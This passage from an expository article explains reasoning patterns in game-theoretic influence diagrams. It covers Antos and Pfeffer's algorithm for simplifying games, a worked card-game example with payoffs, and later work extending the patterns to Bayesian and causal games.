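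Some of the patterns are easy to guess. The principal manipulates the agent with the price, and a good agent works hard at first to signal its type. A bad agent may also work hard in the first round to get a high price in the second. Less obviously, the principal's first offer affects what the principal can learn. A very high price may get high effort from both types, so the principal learns little about the agent's type from the result. A moderate price risks poor work but is more informative. The agent can also infer its current reputation from the first price, and if it thinks that reputation is already low, it may see no point in working hard. The algorithm finds only the paths, and Antos and Pfeffer supply these interpretations.

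### When having no pattern means indifference

Antos and Pfeffer state Pfeffer and Gal's result in terms of two properties. A decision is *motivated* if, in some context, two of its options give its owner different expected utilities, with all the other rules held fixed. It is *effective* if it has at least one of the four patterns. The theorem is that every motivated decision is effective if all players use *well-distinguishing* strategies. In that case, a player whose decision has none of the patterns gets the same expected utility from every option, whatever they observe.

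A strategy is well-distinguishing if the player never lets a choice depend on information that is irrelevant to that player's utility. The broker's strategy of recommending the good fund is not well-distinguishing, because the broker gains nothing by distinguishing between the funds. Every game has at least one Nash equilibrium in well-distinguishing strategies, but assuming that players use only such strategies can rule out the best equilibria.

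*Using Reasoning Patterns to Simplify Games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2008) gives an example where the theorem fails without this assumption. A card is high, medium or low with equal probability. Player A sees it and tells player B what it is, truthfully or not. B then guesses the card and wins $30 for a correct guess. A wins $10 if B guesses "high", $5 for "medium" and $1 for "low", whatever the card is. Player C also sees the card and makes a choice that B can see. C wins $30 if this choice differs from B's guess.

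A's message has no reasoning pattern, because A's preferences don't depend on the card. But if B always repeats what A says, A strictly prefers to say "high", which earns $10 instead of $5 or $1, so A's decision is motivated despite having no pattern. If A always says "high" and C's choice doesn't depend on the card, B does no worse by repeating A's message, since every guess is right a third of the time. These strategies can therefore be part of a Nash equilibrium, although B's strategy isn't well-distinguishing.

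Pfeffer and Gal also prove a converse, that if a decision has one of the four patterns, its owner cares about the choice for some probabilities and payoffs. As with value of information, this doesn't mean that the owner cares in every model. Antos and Pfeffer point out that a signalling pattern may exist even though the first player's best action is always the same, so the second player can learn nothing from that action. They also note that players in a zero-sum game have no reason to signal anything useful to each other, or to believe such a signal.

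### Simplifying a game

Finding a Nash equilibrium is hard in general, and no known algorithm is fast on all games. Antos and Pfeffer use the patterns to make a game smaller before anyone tries to solve it. Their algorithm repeats two steps until nothing changes:

1. It replaces each decision that has no reasoning pattern with a chance node that picks every option with equal probability, and removes the information links into it.
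2. It runs Milch and Koller's algorithm to remove unnecessary links from the remaining decisions.

With $D$ decisions, $N$ nodes and $E$ arrows, the running time is at most proportional to $D^2N^2E$. Antos and Pfeffer prove that the order of removals doesn't affect the result. Every equilibrium of the simplified game, they also prove, is an equilibrium of the original if the players whose decisions the algorithm replaced choose at random, but the original can have other equilibria.

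In the card game, the algorithm removes all four information links. B learns nothing from A's message, and C has no reason to look at the card, so B learns nothing from C's choice either. The original game tree has $3^4 = 81$ endpoints, while the simplified game has two trees with 9 endpoints each. The reduction grows quickly with more players like C. With ten of them, the original tree has $3^{13} = 1{,}594{,}323$ endpoints, and the simplified game has eleven trees with 99 endpoints in total.

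Antos and Pfeffer use the same game to show that simplifying can lose a good equilibrium. If A always says "high", B repeats it, and C chooses "medium" or "low", then under the rules A, B and C have expected winnings of $10, $10 and $30. (The paper prints $20 for C, which doesn't fit the rules.) In the simplified game B can't hear A, so this equilibrium is no longer available. The paper compares it with an equilibrium of the simplified game in which everyone chooses at random, where A expects about $5.33, B $10 and C $20.

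However, this comparison doesn't show that the players have lost anything. In the simplified game, B is still indifferent between all three guesses, so there is another equilibrium in which B always guesses "high", C chooses something else, and the winnings are again $10, $10 and $30. The broker game shows a loss more clearly, because both players get 0 in every equilibrium of its simplified version.

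Antos and Pfeffer acknowledge other limits. The patterns don't show how much a player could gain from an action. It is also unclear how much time the algorithm saves on typical games, or whether people ignore observations that don't affect their payoffs.

### Later work on games and causes

In an ordinary multi-agent diagram, all the players agree on what game they are playing. Antos and Pfeffer (2011), in *Reasoning Patterns in Bayesian Games*, extend the patterns to games where players may have private information and different beliefs about the game. They show that every decision a player has a reason to think about still has a pattern. In their example, either none or exactly two of the members of an intelligence agency are secretly working against it. Without knowing the exact payoffs, an analyst can use the patterns to find which members could gain by misreporting and which reports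 they would falsify. Antos and Pfeffer also report that people made better decisions in a complex game when given advice based on the patterns.

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) combines these diagrams with causal models to develop *causal games*, in which an analyst can ask what would happen after an intervention as well as what the players would do in equilibrium. When the graph contains other players and not just chance nodes, the effect of an intervention can depend on whether those players know about it when they choose their strategies. In the car game, this determined whether the inspection helped or hurt the seller.

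Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, describe how researchers have used models of this family to define honesty, deception and manipulation by AI systems. Their framework adds constraints on decisions and lets analysts build large models from smaller ones, but it covers only a single agent, and they leave games to future work.
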